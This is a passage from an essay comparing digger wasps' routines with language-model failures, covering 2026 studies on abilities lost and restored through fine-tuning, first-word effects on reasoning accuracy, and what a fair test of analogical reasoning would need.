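Two results from 2026 show more directly that a model can fail at something it is able to do. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* describes a model that already solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. It still solved 95% after training on 579 of its own solutions, about eight times each. After brief further training on everyday instructions, its score fell to 59%, even when the software made it begin by reasoning.

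Adding the word "Wait" whenever the drilled model stopped too early recovered only 41% of the performance it had lost. Under a rule registered before the experiment, recovering less than half counted as losing the ability. But five small training updates on fresh solutions then closed 98% of the gap with a model that hadn't been drilled. Twenty updates on examples of reasoning with almost no mathematics in them worked just as well, so the training was probably restoring a habit of reasoning rather than teaching mathematics.

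By contrast, the same kind of model reached only 38% after 140 training updates on a task it couldn't do at all before, multiplying five-digit numbers in base seven. Fast recovery is therefore some evidence that the ability was already there, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

In the other study, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) changed the first word of small reasoning models' answers. Starting with "Okay" usually led the models to check and revise their work, while "To" led to a short, direct solution. This choice changed accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 20% and the length of answers by up to 5.8 times.

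They also used the unusual-base sums from *Reasoning or Reciting?*. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base seven, one model correctly worked out that the second column gave 4 with 1 to carry, but then wrote 116. When its answer began with "Okay", it checked its work in two ways and got the right answer, 146. Openings like this improved accuracy on such sums by up to 60%. So at least for these models, a poor score in an unfamiliar base partly reflected how their answers happened to begin.

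More checking can make an answer worse. Another small model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The", but when it began with "Okay", its reasoning led to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki. So "Okay" probably doesn't simply make models more capable.

Von Bülow's distinction fits these cases well. The model that wrote 116 was technically capable of the sum, since it answered correctly once something put it in the right state, but in practice it didn't reach that state by itself. An ability that depends on a lucky first word is of little use to a user who needs the answer.

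### How alike are the wasp and the model?

The comparison looks different depending on which feature we choose.

| | Digger wasp | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What formed the routine | Natural selection, with some learning about her own nests | Training on huge amounts of text, then on chosen examples and rewards |
| Width of the niche | Narrow: one step in stocking a nest, though prey sometimes rolls away in nature too | Very wide and hard to map, including some problems nobody had solved |
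| Whether the error has a use | Possibly, if a fresh look protects the nest or stops prey from jamming | Rarely, though the familiar answer can be a sensible guess if a question contains a typing error |
| Adapting within the episode | Many wasps drop the check after several rounds | Repetition often strengthens a loop, but newer agents can write notes and change course |
| How much individuals vary | A lot, between species, between wasps and from day to day | A lot between models, and also between prompts and runs of one model |

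Digger wasps and language models are most alike in how their errors arise. Both have routines that worked well on average in the conditions that formed them, so a routine that usually succeeds can also produce the occasional failure. This supports the idea of a niche, but it doesn't show that either system has no other way to solve the problem.

Variation is harder to compare, because it is unclear what counts as an individual model. Every copy of a model has the same internal connections, so running one model a thousand times is more like testing one wasp on many days than testing a thousand wasps. Brockmann's 31 wasps provide some evidence about variation in their species. To learn as much about language models, researchers would need to test many models with different training. Even then, models trained on one another's answers may be as closely related as the wasps in one of Fabre's colonies.

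Models have a big advantage over wasps as research subjects because researchers can retrain them, read their internal activity and restart the same answer from any word. For example, researchers can give a model five small updates to see whether it recovers an ability, which they can't do with a wasp.

### Failures that outlive their corrections

Retellings of the wasp story left out Fabre's clever colony, and accounts of language models can also leave out replies to the studies they cite. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues cited GSM-Symbolic as showing that models' reasoning is highly sensitive to minor changes. They didn't mention the later re-analysis and follow-up tests that cast doubt on much of its evidence.

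So far, the scientific literature on language models is better documented than the retellings of the wasp story. Long and colleagues describe both sides of the alphabet dispute, for example, whereas Wooldridge didn't even give his readers Fabre's name. Keijzer suggests that the wasp story lasts because an agent suddenly turns into a mechanism. The same might be true of the story about a chatbot that tells someone to walk to the car wash, though nobody seems to have tested that either.

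Results about models go out of date much faster than results about wasps. A naturalist can still repeat Fabre's test on the same species, but Lewis and Mitchell couldn't finish testing GPT-3 because it was no longer available. So a sentence such as "language models can't reason by analogy", like Wooldridge's "never thinks", presents what one subject did on one occasion as a permanent fact about its kind.

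### What would a fair test need?

Researchers testing whether a model can reason by analogy should first write down which changes to a puzzle the ability ought to survive, and why. Otherwise they can always narrow their definition of the ability after a failure or widen it after a success. They should also check that each changed puzzle has a solution, and that the scoring allows for any other rule that fits the example.

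People should take the same test as the model, with the same instructions and practice. If people score 51.5%, a model's score of 45% is little evidence of what the model lacks. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that several researchers also recommend methods from the study of animals, which can't be told what a test is for.

Then the researchers need to deal with the likely obstacles one at a time. If they suspect that counting is the obstacle, they can test it separately, and then provide the letters' positions without allowing any extra reasoning. If they suspect that the model isn't trying the right method, they can vary the first word or give the model a little training on unrelated problems. They should give the same help to a second model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the help is probably teaching the skill or giving away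 the answer.

The opposite mistake is to credit a machine with human competence just because its results match people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 paper on a model that imitates people's choices in psychology experiments, calls this the "ascription fallacy".

Centaur is trained to match people's behaviour, so *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that its success shows at most that it can imitate people across many tasks described in words. A model that passes the scrambled-alphabet tests should therefore be tested on new scrambled alphabets, with rules that don't appear in any public set of puzzles.

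If the model still fails after all this help, the researchers have the kind of evidence that the sign-language experiment gave about Nim. They could reasonably conclude that this model lacks the ability they described, although a later model might have it.
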